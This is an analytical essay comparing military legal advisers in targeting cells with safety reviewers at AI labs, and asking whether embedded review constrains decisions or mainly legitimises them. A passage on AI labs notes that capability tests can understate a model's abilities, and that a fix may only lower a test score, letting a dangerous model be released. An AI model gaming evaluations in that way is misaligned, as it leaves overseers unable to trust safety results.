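# Do embedded safety reviewers constrain AI development or mainly legitimise it?

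## What embedded reviewers do in targeting cells and AI labs

An embedded reviewer is paid by an organisation to judge, from inside its decision process, whether colleagues' proposals meet legal or safety rules. Armies place lawyers in targeting cells, the groups of officers, analysts and advisers that propose, vet and approve military strikes. Companies that build advanced AI models have safety staff take part in the process of deciding which models to train, use and release. In both settings the reviewer sees material that outsiders don't, and usually advises someone more senior who makes the decision.

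People disagree about what an embedded reviewer achieves. The reviewer might stop a bad decision that no outsider would hear about in time, or might do little more than let everyone say that a review took place.

The military version of embedded review is older and has a longer record. Its reviewer, the military legal adviser, is a uniformed lawyer who advises commanders on the law of armed conflict. Americans call this officer a judge advocate, or JAG.

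### How lawyers entered targeting

During the Second World War, American military lawyers had almost nothing to do with choosing targets. "We were a part of the overhead," wrote Colonel Howard Brundage, an Army judge advocate. The geographer Craig Jones quotes him in a short history, *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2021). Jones interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel, mostly about American and Israeli practice, so his account relies a good deal on what lawyers say about their own importance.

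In Vietnam, officers physically locked lawyers out of the control centres where they picked air targets. In 1968, American troops killed more than 300 civilians at My Lai. An Army investigation found that poor training in the laws of war was one of many causes, and in 1974 the Department of Defense set up its Law of War Program. The program gave lawyers a role in teaching soldiers the law and drafting rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how a force may use violence.

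A second motive came from the belief, held by many who had served in Vietnam, that legal restrictions had helped lose the war. Military lawyers answered that many of those restrictions were political, and that the laws of war give armies rights as well as duties. In the following decades, they often told commanders that the law allowed something the commanders had assumed was illegal. So from early on, the lawyers could both help prevent another My Lai and tell commanders how much force the law permitted.

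Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level", but the treaty defines neither phrase. The United States never joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

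American lawyers first vetted air targets systematically in the Gulf War of 1990–91, working from Central Command's headquarters in Tampa and from bunkers in Riyadh. A footnote in Jones's *In good faith* (2021) records similar work on a smaller scale in Panama in 1989 and on naval targets during the Vietnam War. After 2001 the United States and its allies ran much of the air war in Iraq and Afghanistan from the Combined Air Operations Center at Al Udeid in Qatar, with lawyers on hand around the clock. The base moved the lawyers' sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor so they could reach it within minutes. One legal adviser told Jones of giving input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone.

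### The law they apply

Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026) on the war with Iran sets out the three main targeting rules. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, and to choose the time, weapon or method that spares civilians where this gives up no military advantage.

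The rules of targeting law require judgment, which leaves a lot of room for advice. A building becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage, and both conditions depend on how people are using the building now. Proportionality means weighing civilian lives against military gain, which have no common unit. The people who plan and approve an attack must judge proportionality beforehand, on the information reasonably available to them.

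Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law but never looser, so a commander may have to refuse a legal strike or refer it to a superior.

### One planned strike

Suppose analysts believe that an enemy force is storing rockets in a warehouse beside a street market. The American process for getting from that belief to an approved strike has about five stages, which the Joint Targeting School (2017) lays out in its student guide.

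Analysts begin with a target folder, which records the target's location and function, why it matters, the sources for each claim, and what else a bomb might hit.

Vetting comes next. Intelligence staff check whether a target is what the command thinks it is. The command asks outside agencies, normally the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each can concur, concur partially, not concur, or reply that it has no reporting or expertise. If an agency doesn't answer, the command must not treat its silence as agreement and must tell the commander or the officer who validates targets. Commanders can skip vetting, though the school advises against it.

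The lawyer's formal role begins at the third stage, validation. The lawyer advises the commander, or a general or admiral acting for the commander, on whether attacking the warehouse would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the answer is yes, the warehouse joins the list of targets open for attack, or a restricted list with conditions such as "not in daytime". If the answer is no, it comes off the list of candidates and may join the no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. Validation means only that an attack would be lawful on present intelligence, and doesn't authorise one.

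Specialists then choose a weapon and an aim point and estimate the harm to civilians. This normally happens after validation, so a lawyer who reviewed the target only at validation would miss the figures needed to judge proportionality. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine, *Targeting*, therefore requires judge advocates to be constantly available at every stage. Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, points out that the estimation method does not account for secondary explosions or civilians who unexpectedly pass through the area. Both would be central to judging a strike on a rocket store beside a market.

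Parts of the force nominate targets, staff merge and rank the nominations, and the commander approves the list. Targets usually outnumber aircraft, so planners draw a line on the list below which they don't expect to strike. Approved targets go into an air tasking order, which at Central Command typically looks two days ahead, according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* (2026). The most sensitive campaigns add more layers of review. In the 1999 Kosovo war, according to the Army JAG Corps, lawyers studied detailed pictures of each potential target and wrote a preliminary analysis. The selections then went to the head of US European Command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President and finally NATO.

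A lawyer reviewing the warehouse as a target mostly asks questions. Todd Huntley, a former Navy JAG who advised special operations task forces between 2006 and 2016, would ask analysts for "specific and articulable facts", such as how recent the picture was, how reliable the source was, and what connected the building to the enemy. Then come questions about whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would do. Huntley found that making an analyst explain the reasoning aloud either strengthened the case or exposed a gap in it. Tony Montgomery, the legal member of the group that reviewed every fixed target for European Command during the Kosovo campaign, emphasises assumptions in *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*. There are always some, about the weather, the weapon or whether anyone will be inside, and they tend to surface only once someone has sifted the facts. Montgomery thinks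 the lawyer's job is to speak up when an assumption goes beyond what a reasonable person would accept.

One lawyer told Jones that "No legal objection" was all it took to clear a strike. The lawyer's answer can also include conditions or warn that the strike needs approval from higher up, but it is always advice. West (2026), in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, quotes the standard formula: "JAGs advise; commanders decide." A former American commander told The Economist that the lawyer never says no, only "You can do that, but here are the consequences."

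Practice is murkier than the formula. Lawyers from both the American and Israeli forces told Jones that commanders kept asking them "can we go ahead?", which is a request for permission, and permission is something these lawyers have no formal power to give. (Who can actually refuse, in armies and in labs, is a subject of its own.)

### Planned strikes and urgent ones

The warehouse is an example of deliberate targeting, in which the force knows about the target in advance and plans the strike. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations, such as a rocket crew setting up in a field, and the decision takes hours or minutes. The same law applies to both, but in dynamic targeting the force has less time, less intelligence and fewer weapons to choose from.

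Jones says deliberate targeting takes weeks or months, while Just Security says it typically happens hours or days in advance. Both may be right, since a building can be on file for months and be added to a tasking order only two days before the attack.

A lawyer can still be involved when a strike is urgent. A special operations task force in Baghdad, which cleared many thousands of strikes against the Islamic State, gave a table tennis paddle, red on one side and green on the other, to each person whose approval it needed. The commander authorised the strike when every paddle showed green. "Sometimes it took seconds," an official told Jones. In other cases, nobody consults a lawyer.

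The careful five-stage path is the exception. In the campaign against the Islamic State that began in 2014, about 85% of targets were dynamic, according to Jones's Lieber Institute article. Deliberate targeting is speeding up as well. The 2017 guide let a command send the intelligence agencies at most 20 targets for vetting in ten working days, because the agencies had limited capacity. In 2026 a European general told The Economist that software was taking armed forces from ten targets a day to 300, with hopes of 3,000. The two figures come from different forces and count different things, but a reviewer who needs an hour per target can't keep up with 300 a day.

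### One model through a lab

AI labs have a comparable path for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. It is based on a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards and decisions dangerous capabilities require. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. By the end of 2025 there were twelve, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared them. The path below is a composite that no lab follows exactly.

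Staff test the model for dangerous abilities during training and again before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the most common worries as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. In one kind of test, testers give novices access to the model and measure how much further they get with a dangerous task. Testers have to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because otherwise it looks safer than it is.

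Staff then compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI, for example, uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives real help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat, and OpenAI will not deploy it without sufficient safeguards. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the safeguards must then be in place even during development. Of the twelve frameworks, nine contain thresholds of some kind, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

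Next, safety reviewers make a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Other labs divide these powers differently. OpenAI's own arrangement may change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

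A lab may go through this more than once for the same model. Its own staff and systems often use a model before the public does, and this internal deployment carries its own risks.

"Safety team" can mean four kinds of staff. Catastrophic-risk teams do the work just described and look for rare, very large harms. Product-safety teams handle everyday harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation material or discriminatory outputs. Most of the frameworks leave those harms out, though Cohere built its framework around them. Ethics teams ask about fairness and effects on society, including whether a product is a good idea at all. Policy teams write the rules for users or deal with governments. A lab can have a strong team of one kind and hardly any of another, so evidence about product-safety staff does little to show whether anyone could halt a dangerous training run.

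Targeting cells and AI labs follow a similar process. Staff gather facts, a reviewer compares them with a rule and makes a recommendation, and someone senior decides. But a military lawyer judges a particular act at a particular place, while a safety reviewer judges an ability and has to guess what millions of users, or the model itself, might do with it. Four outside agencies may vote on what the warehouse is, whereas the lab mostly tests its own model, though METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports from outside in 2026. The lawyer also applies rules made by states, while the safety reviewer mostly applies a policy written by the employer. California now requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it.

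### Constraint and legitimation

A reviewer constrains an organisation if it makes a different decision than it would have made without the reviewer. A reviewer legitimises a decision if the review makes it more acceptable, to the people who make it or to outsiders, whether or not the review changes anything.

A review can constrain a decision, legitimise it, do both, or do neither, though people often treat the two as rival descriptions of the same job. In the earlier example, suppose the commander plans to bomb the warehouse at noon.

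| | The review makes the decision more acceptable | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The review changes the decision** | The lawyer asks when the market closes. The commander moves the strike to 3 a.m., and a spokesman later mentions the legal review. | The lawyer asks the same question. The commander moves the strike, grumbling. Nobody takes comfort from the review or hears of it. |
| **The review changes nothing** | The lawyer has no legal objection. The commander, who would have struck at noon anyway, feels easier about it, and the spokesman mentions the review. | The lawyer's note goes into the file unread. The strike happens at noon, and nobody mentions the note. |

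A lawyer constrains a commander only if the commander would have acted differently alone, which nobody observes. A strike cancelled after a lawyer objects might have been cancelled anyway because of cloud. A lawyer can also constrain planners without objecting. Planners who know that the lawyer will ask about a nearby market may never propose a noon strike. This anticipatory compliance leaves almost no trace in the records.

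A reviewer can also change a decision towards more force, as when a lawyer persuades a hesitant commander that a strike is lawful. Montgomery counted advice on the right to use force as part of the job, alongside advice on restraint. Such a change strictly fits the definition of constraint, but the word describes it poorly, so it helps to ask whether each change made the action safer or merely possible.

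When critics talk of rubber-stamping, or approval regardless of what a proposal contains, they have the bottom-left cell in mind. But an honest review can also end up there. Perhaps the market had closed for good, the noon plan was lawful, and the lawyer would have opposed a worse one. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the lawyer would have done with a different plan. Similarly, if a lab's safety group clears a model and leadership releases it on schedule, the group may have searched seriously and found nothing wrong, or it may have been unable to find anything wrong under any circumstances. The published safety report could look much the same in either case.

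## The case that embedded reviewers change decisions

People who think embedded reviewers constrain their organisations rely heavily on what reviewers remember, because reviewers often know whether they changed anything and outsiders usually don't. Much of the evidence for this view comes from two American law professors, Laura Dickinson and Michael Scharf, who asked government lawyers what they had done.

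The main argument is that embedded reviewers hear of a decision while it is still easy to change, whereas courts and journalists tend to learn of it after someone has carried it out. Military planners who are still arguing over a strike, for example, can easily move it to another hour, choose a smaller bomb or drop the idea.

### Lawyers on the battlefield

*Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (Dickinson, 2010) draws on interviews with about twenty American judge advocates who worked alongside troops in combat and talked to commanders daily. They described vetting targets, training troops and revising rules of engagement.

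Vetting is the most visible of these jobs, but it affects one strike at a time. Training reaches soldiers who will never speak to a lawyer before they fire. A revised rule of engagement can reach further. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint may shoot at any car that doesn't stop, and drivers keep missing the signal at night. A lawyer who gets the commander to require lights and a warning shot first changes what happens at every checkpoint under that command, without reviewing individual shootings.

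Dickinson's fairly modest conclusion is that lawyers in the field can help produce decisions that comply with international law, and that they are most likely to do so in an organisation with certain features. She names four conditions for an effective compliance unit, a group whose job is to get colleagues to follow the rules.

The first is integration with operational staff. A lawyer who lives and plans with a unit hears about operations early and learns enough about weapons and intelligence to suggest workable alternatives. A lawyer in an office in another city would find it hard to ask analysts the questions Huntley asked.

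A lawyer who works closely with a commander may start to see every strike as the commander sees it. This is one reason for the second condition, commitment to the rules. A lawyer who thinks of the rules as paperwork will look for wording that gets the strike approved, but one who believes that proportionality protects something important will raise an awkward question even when nobody would notice if it went unasked.

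Dickinson's third condition is an independent hierarchy. An Army captain who tells a colonel that a plan is unlawful is contradicting someone three ranks higher. It helps if a senior lawyer elsewhere can back the captain up, and if the colonel doesn't control the captain's next promotion.

Finally, the unit needs some power to reward compliance or punish breaches, because busy people tend to ignore advice when ignoring it has no consequences. Judge advocates don't command the troops they advise, but their corps also prosecutes soldiers at courts-martial, so troops have a reason to listen when a judge advocate warns that an act would be a crime.

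The conditions partly conflict. Planners may tell less to a lawyer who could help punish them, and a lawyer with a fully separate chain of command may not hear about the plan at all. The interviews can't show how much each condition matters by itself, because all the lawyers served in one country's forces under broadly similar arrangements. The State Department's lawyers are a rough comparison, because they had good access to decisions but much less independence.

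### Policies that presidents gave up

The State Department's Legal Adviser runs an office of more than 170 lawyers. Officials normally need the office's clearance before making any major foreign policy decision.

In *International Law in Crisis*, Scharf (2009) responded to two other law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who had argued that states follow international law only when it suits them. Posner compared this to a society whose few laws tell people to eat every day and wear clothes in cold weather. Everyone obeys these laws, but only because they would do those things anyway. The same doubt applies to a reviewer who objects only to things the organisation would have avoided without the review.

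To meet it, Scharf asked about crises, when a government has the strongest reasons to ignore the law. In April 2004 he and Paul Williams, who had both worked in L, brought eight former Legal Advisers together in Washington for a day. Each described the three most important crises of their time in office and took questions from the others. Two more, who had served under George W. Bush, later answered questions by email.

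Several recalled advice that officials had followed reluctantly. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, the Carter administration decided not to use force against Iran's embassy in Washington. Legal Adviser Roberts Owen said that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had concluded, on L's advice, that Iran's wrongdoing would not justify wrongdoing by the United States.

In 1985, terrorists attacked passengers at the Rome and Vienna airports, and it emerged that Libya had given them passports. Abe Sofaer, then the Legal Adviser, persuaded officials not to attack Libya because the United States had not yet announced that it might strike states that supported terrorists, and had not tried every peaceful option. By 1986 it had done both. After a bombing at a disco in Germany killed American service members, it launched an airstrike on Libya with Sofaer's full support. His advice had delayed the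 use of force and attached conditions to it, but did not prevent it.

Conrad Harper's example is from 1994, when the United States was supplying the Peruvian air force with live intelligence and the Peruvians mistakenly shot down a civilian aircraft. Harper's office advised that the policy could not continue under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, and officials reluctantly ended it. The lawyers' influence is harder to judge here, because the policy had just led to a disaster and officials might have suspended it for that reason alone.

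The most persuasive case of lawyers changing a President's decision involves José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom Texas had sentenced to death for the rape and murder of two teenage girls. The Texas authorities had not told him of his right to contact his consulate, and the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must reconsider such cases. John Bellinger, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, recounted that his office convinced the White House to issue a presidential memorandum telling state courts to comply. President Bush was a former governor of Texas who supported the death penalty, so it is hard to believe he would have done this without legal advice. His administration then defended the memorandum at the Supreme Court, which ruled that he had no authority to override Texas, so the result did not change.

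These advisers had far less independence than Dickinson's conditions require. Most were political appointees, and most admitted favouring the administration's preferred reading wherever the law was unclear. But they seem to have changed some important decisions when the rule was clear and someone senior cared about it.

The lawyers could also change a decision by offering another way to reach the same goal. The advisers thought L kept its influence by finding "a solution for every difficulty" rather than a difficulty for every solution. After the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988, for example, L helped negotiate the agreements that put two Libyan suspects before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. Officials have more reason to invite a lawyer to the next meeting if that lawyer can propose alternatives as well as object.

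Michael Matheson, who spent thirty years in L, doubted that presidents would often decide against using force they considered essential to national security because a Legal Adviser objected. He thought the law constrained them more on economic and environmental matters. When a president was set on using force, the lawyers could still influence how it was used and how the government justified it.

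### Keeping the lawyers out

Scharf also treats officials' avoidance of the lawyers as evidence of the lawyers' influence. In an interview that Harper's published as *Is International Law Really Law?* (2010), he said the advisers recalled only four occasions in thirty years when officials had deliberately excluded them. These were the mining of Nicaragua's harbours, the Iran-Contra affair, the kidnapping of a Mexican doctor whom American authorities wanted to try, and the drafting of the memos that approved harsh interrogation after 2001. If legal advice made no difference, officials would have had little reason to hide their plans from the lawyers.

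I find this a better argument than most of the success stories, because it doesn't depend on lawyers' estimates of their own persuasiveness.

Still, officials may have had other motives for keeping L out. Davis Robinson, a Legal Adviser under Reagan, recalled colleagues complaining that L was slow and would take over any project it joined. William Taft, the Legal Adviser when the interrogation memos were written, thought the drafters feared a leak. Officials might therefore exclude a reviewer who could cause delay and embarrassment, even if that reviewer could not change the President's mind.

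### Plans that nobody submits

Anticipatory compliance could be a reviewer's largest effect. Suppose planners send a new lawyer 100 proposed strikes and the lawyer objects to ten, all for the same reason. The planners learn the reason, so the next month they leave out the ten strikes of that kind and submit 90. The lawyer objects to none. The refusal rate has fallen from 10% to zero, though the lawyer is preventing as many strikes as before.

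Training and rules of engagement work in much the same way, since people learn from both in advance what a lawyer would say. Defenders of embedded review can therefore argue that a low refusal rate is a sign of success. But a lawyer who approves everything also has a low refusal rate, so other evidence is needed to distinguish effective review from automatic approval.

Expecting a refusal can also lead people to go around the reviewer, as the four cases from the State Department show. Whether they do that or revise the plan probably depends on how easily they can get away with avoiding review. Franklin Berman, a former British Legal Adviser, told Scharf's group that it was a "cardinal sin" in the Foreign Office to submit a policy without saying that the lawyers had been consulted. A senior official or minister would send it back. Under a rule like that, an official gains very little by hiding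 a doubtful plan from the lawyers, and revising it is easier. The American advisers wanted their government to adopt a similar rule.

### Working inside an AI lab

The case for safety reviewers inside AI labs also rests on timing. If testers find halfway through training that a model gives novices real help with a known biological threat, a reviewer who works with the developers can ask them to remove some of the remaining training data, build filters, or limit which staff may use the model. The same discovery is much harder to act on after release, because customers have built products on the model and, if the company has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't recall the copies.

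Most of the labs' own frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting development, and a lab can't apply those conditions unless someone assesses the model before it is finished. An outside evaluator could do some of this work, but only if the lab chooses to give access or a law requires it.

A related argument is that if someone who worries about dangerous AI turns down a safety job at a lab, the lab may hire someone who worries less or leave the post empty. A worried person who accepts the job learns things that outsiders don't know, and is already at the company if its leaders later become more willing to listen.

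Bellinger's account of the Bush administration's second term supports this last point. L's lawyers, whom officials had shut out of the early decisions on detainees, led efforts inside the government to adopt a firmer legal framework. They helped Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice persuade the administration to move senior al-Qaeda prisoners out of secret CIA custody in September 2006. But the Supreme Court had ruled earlier that year that the Geneva Conventions' minimum protections covered such prisoners, and Congress had already banned inhumane treatment. The lawyers had a proposal ready when this outside pressure made their colleagues need one, but it is much less clear that they would have won without that pressure.

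Safety staff at a lab can easily meet Dickinson's first condition, because they may share offices, data and deadlines with the developers. Many presumably meet the second, because they chose the work out of concern about the risks. The other two conditions are harder to meet in a company whose leaders both employ the reviewers and decide whether to accept their advice.

A reviewer who helps developers fix a problem in March also removes a reason to delay the release in June. The public gets a safer model on time if the fix works, but if it only lowers the score on the test that found the problem, the reviewer has helped the company release a dangerous model. The company could describe both cases as safety staff working closely with developers.

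### How far to trust the witnesses

Dickinson and Scharf both relied on accounts from lawyers, and a lawyer who has spent a career advising commanders or presidents would like to think the advice mattered. Dickinson concedes that her interviewees' accounts may be self-serving. Scharf warns of selective memory and notes that the advisers chose which crises to discuss and that he chose which quotations to print.

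The 1985 hijacking of the *Achille Lauro*, an Italian cruise ship, by Palestinian terrorists shows how much the choice of source can matter. American fighter jets diverted an Egyptian airliner carrying the man behind the hijacking to a NATO base in Italy. According to Scharf's article, President Reagan followed advice from L, the State Department's legal office, and did not authorise force if the airliner refused to comply. Scharf and Williams later published the advisers' recollections as a book, *Shaping Foreign Policy in Times of Crisis*. Daskal's review of the same title reports that Sofaer, one of the advisers, said the plane was not shot down out of deference to a deal between Egypt and the hijackers. Both reasons may have played a part, but a reader of the article alone would credit the lawyers with the whole decision.

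Daskal, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks the book plays down cases in which lawyers fitted the law to a policy that officials had already chosen. She also points out that officials who respect international law are the ones likely to consult their lawyers and follow the advice, while those who see it as a nuisance leave the lawyers out. Owen described Vance as "a good law-abiding lawyer", so he might have left the Iranian embassy alone without any advice. But even a law-abiding official may not know what the law requires, and Daskal thinks the excluded advisers were probably right that they could have improved the policies they were not consulted on.

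Sofaer saw a "strong correlation" between disastrous policies and failing to consult the lawyers first. The correlation rests on a few cases that the lawyers themselves picked, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq doesn't fit it. Officials fully consulted Taft about that war, and he advised that earlier Security Council resolutions could justify it.

Neither study compares its officials with similar officials who had no lawyer. Private military contractors are the closest comparison, since they guarded convoys and questioned prisoners in the same wars but worked outside the military chain of command. However, they also differed from soldiers in training, pay and discipline, so a worse record among contractors wouldn't show what the lawyers contributed. Comparing army units with and without lawyers would be better, but it could also mislead, because an army has good reason to send its lawyers where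 it expects the hardest decisions. Those units might kill more civilians even if all their lawyers did excellent work.

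## The case that embedded reviewers mainly legitimise decisions

The main evidence for the opposite view also comes from lawyers' accounts of their own work. Craig Jones interviewed the same sort of people as Dickinson, but in *The War Lawyers* (2020) he argues that while lawyers sometimes restrain violence, they also enable it, make it look legitimate and sometimes extend it. He writes that the law is "also a medium of violence", in a passage that the defence lawyer Michael Karnavas quotes in his *Book Review*.

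Jones doesn't think the lawyers are bad people, or that replacing them would fix the rest of the system. His evidence comes from the two armed forces most willing to talk, and Britain's was not willing. He describes lawyers finding permissions that commanders thought they lacked, reassuring the people who kill, and supplying a defence for use in public. Finding a permission changes what happens, but supplying a defence may not.

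### Permissions commanders didn't know they had

The lawyers who told American commanders after Vietnam that the law allowed more than the commanders thought also renamed their subject. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a few dozen of them, writing mostly in small journals, began calling it "operational law". In the interview *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024), Jones explains that the new name put some distance between their advice and "international law", a phrase that commanders distrusted. The lawyers also promoted law as a "force multiplier", meaning something that makes the same troops more effective.

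Jones's best example of lawyers widening the range of lawful targets comes from Israel. In peacetime, soldiers and police may kill only as a last resort, but in an armed conflict soldiers may attack enemy fighters without first trying less lethal means. When the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in 2000, the Israeli military lawyer Daniel Reisner argued that Israel was in an "armed conflict short of war", a phrase he told Jones he had made up one evening. On that view, the army could kill some people whom it would otherwise have had to try to arrest.

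Critics contested the idea, but the United States and Britain later used similar ones to justify their own targeted killings, according to Gregory's *Book Review* (2021). Reisner said openly that "an act that is forbidden today becomes permissible if executed by enough countries".

Lawyers can also widen the category of military targets. If they include anything that sustains the enemy's war effort, an attacker can bomb an electrical grid. Karnavas notes that such an attack on Iraq's grid could kill thousands of civilians through its after-effects. Military planners often know about this slower harm, but according to Jones, as reported by Gregory, the legal calculation leaves it out.

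A lawyer who persuades a commander that a power station is a lawful target has influence, but the people who depended on the station are worse off. Jones can therefore believe nearly everything Dickinson's interviewees said about their importance and still disagree with her about whether their influence protects civilians. His interviews can't show how often legal advice encourages an attack and how often it discourages one.

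He also points to how much the rules themselves change. American commanders must ask a superior before a strike if the number of expected civilian deaths is above a cut-off. Jones gives some of the figures in Platform's *Law and Urban Warfare*. The cut-off was 30 in Baghdad in 2003 and 35 in Afghanistan in 2008. In the campaign against the Islamic State it was reportedly zero in mid-2015, and a year later it was 50 for a strike on a bank full of the group's cash. The cut-off determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is legal, so these changes don't show that lawyers stretched the law. But a lawyer who applied the cut-off just as carefully in 2015 and 2016 would have referred very different strikes to a superior.

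### "More like a chaplain"

Jones's article for the Lieber Institute describes how commanders wanted moral absolution as well as advice from one senior Air Force lawyer, who told Jones that the job made him feel "more like a chaplain than a lawyer". Another lawyer in the article described legal support as a vital part of getting people to kill on the state's behalf.

Formally, the commander makes the targeting decision. But when Jones asked ten American commanders who was responsible for a targeting operation, eight said the lawyer was and two said the responsibility was shared. The lawyers said the commander was responsible. The sample is small, but if these answers are typical, there are strikes where the commander and the lawyer, the two people best placed to object, each think the other has taken responsibility.

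Reisner told Jones about a meeting that shows how this can happen. Officers wanted to kill people who were interrogating one of Israel's informants, but they didn't know who was in the buildings next door. They asked Reisner for a yes or no. He told them that he only gave advice and the decision was theirs. Then he remarked that there was no washing on the lines, which in summer suggested that nobody was home. In effect, he cleared the strike by filling a gap in the officers' intelligence with a guess. As Levin points out, the lines might have been empty because it wasn't washing day.

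Legal advice also covers only whether a strike is lawful, which may not be what troubles the commander. Jones writes in *Almost divine power* (2021) that the limits of the law are "not always helpful for navigating right from wrong". Suppose a commander feels uneasy about bombing a family home to kill one fighter, and the lawyer advises that the expected harm would not be excessive. That advice leaves open whether the commander should strike. If the commander takes it as reassurance and stops worrying, the review may have removed the only thing that would have prevented the strike.

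The interviews are good evidence that commanders want this comfort and get it, but much weaker evidence that the comfort leads to extra strikes, since nobody can say which strikes commanders would have called off without it.

### A defence for outsiders

When Israel was accused of war crimes in Gaza in 2008–09, it publicised how closely its military lawyers had supervised the bombing. This was how Jones first learned that military lawyers existed. The Israeli politician Tzipi Livni later spoke of a "legal iron dome" over the army, a reference to the country's missile-defence system.

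Legal review works as a defence partly because the law judges commanders on what they knew at the time. If a strike kills the wrong people, a file showing that analysts checked the target and a lawyer cleared it helps the army to blame faulty intelligence. In February 1991 American bombs killed at least 408 civilians in the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad. Thirty years later General Merrill McPeak, a former Air Force chief of staff, still called it a legitimate military target. Jones asked people involved in the planning what they could have done to find out who was inside, and whether another day of surveillance would have been enough. He would like the law to judge commanders on what they should have known.

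This is the least supported part of Jones's argument. In Society and Space's review of *The War Lawyers*, the political scientist Tracey Blasenheim complains that the book has "virtually no examples" of legal review persuading anyone. The United States and Israel have spent billions on legal review, and most of the world still doesn't regard their military actions as legitimate. Blasenheim wonders whether the real audience is the people who pull the trigger, in which case reassuring them would matter more than publicity. But a legal defence may only need to satisfy a military investigator or an allied government.

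### Laws that suit armies

David Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, thinks the problem is the law as much as the lawyers. He made the argument in his book *Of War and Law* (2006) and more briefly in a lecture, *Modern War and Modern Law* (2007). Killing on a battlefield isn't murder, he told The Harvard Crimson in *Prof Rethinks the Laws of War* (2006), because the law gives soldiers who follow certain rules a privilege to kill. A rule against some kinds of killing therefore makes other kinds look acceptable. As Kennedy puts it, "narrowly drawn rules permit a great deal", and legitimise what they permit.

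In 1996 Kennedy helped teach the laws of war to officers in Senegal. One of them asked whether putting a captured guerrilla's head on a stake wouldn't deter the others. The instructors replied that it would turn the villagers against the army, and asked him to imagine that CNN was nearby. Kennedy later suggested, with some unease, that planners could work out a "CNN effect" and add it to the expected costs of a strike. Roughly, it would be:

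extra cost = outrage at the civilian deaths × chance that people learn of them × those people's power to hinder the war

If the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 5%, the extra weight against a strike falls by 90%, even though the same civilians die. A lawyer who advises on this basis may well prevent some strikes, but mostly those that would look bad.

Kennedy compares armies with food and drug companies, which often lobby for federal safety standards. The standards reassure customers and burden cheaper rivals, and if someone dies anyway, the company can say it followed every rule. Kennedy fears that in war this leaves all sides feeling justified and nobody feeling responsible for the deaths. He wants experts to accept the full moral weight of their decisions. Jones doubts this would help much. He knows one military lawyer who felt morally responsible for the strikes he worked on. The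 lawyer was left with something like post-traumatic stress, while the war went on as before.

Roger Normand and Chris Jochnick made a historical version of the argument in *The Legitimation of Violence* (1994). They held that the states that wrote the laws of war deliberately put military necessity ahead of humanitarian aims. In their view, the treaties therefore outlawed little that armies found useful and made what remained legal more respectable.

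The rules on bombing fit this argument well. In 1907 the Hague Conventions banned the bombardment of "undefended" towns, which left governments free to treat most cities as defended. Lawyers drafted stricter rules for air warfare in 1923 and 1938, but states never ratified them. Allied air attacks in the Second World War killed an estimated 300,000 to 500,000 civilians in Germany and 330,000 in Japan. Savarese and Witt (2017), who give these details in *Strategy & Entailments*, nevertheless think the critics draw the wrong conclusion.

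### Commitments that come back later

Laura Ford Savarese and John Fabian Witt agree that Americans have used the laws of war for their own advantage since George Washington's time. But they argue that a legal claim only helps the side making it if other people believe the law is independent of that side. If the law is independent, opponents can use it too, and a government may find that an argument it made for its own advantage also commits it to something it doesn't want.

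During the American Civil War, Lincoln's government blockaded Southern ports. A blockade is an act of war, so this implied that the Confederacy was a lawful enemy. The government also captured Confederate privateers, who had official permission to attack merchant ships, and tried them as pirates, which implied that they were ordinary criminals. At a trial in New York, the defence pointed out that government lawyers were arguing the opposite in the same courthouse, and the jury refused to convict. After the war, the government found it too difficult to try Jefferson Davis for treason, having treated him as a head of state for four years.

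The bombing of German and Japanese cities had legal consequences as well. German defendants at Nuremberg accused the Allies of also killing civilians, and in 1963 a Tokyo court ruled that the atomic bombings had been illegal. More recently, military lawyers whom the United States assigned to defend al-Qaeda suspects at Guantánamo made the prosecutors' work much harder.

Savarese and Witt's examples refute the idea that law only disguises power, but they do less to show that law protects people at the time. Most of the consequences came years later, and Savarese and Witt admit that these are small consolation for those killed at Hiroshima. The best example of restraint is Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who kept Kyoto off the list of atomic bomb targets by appealing to the protection of civilians and cultural sites, though he may have been moved by a personal attachment to the city.

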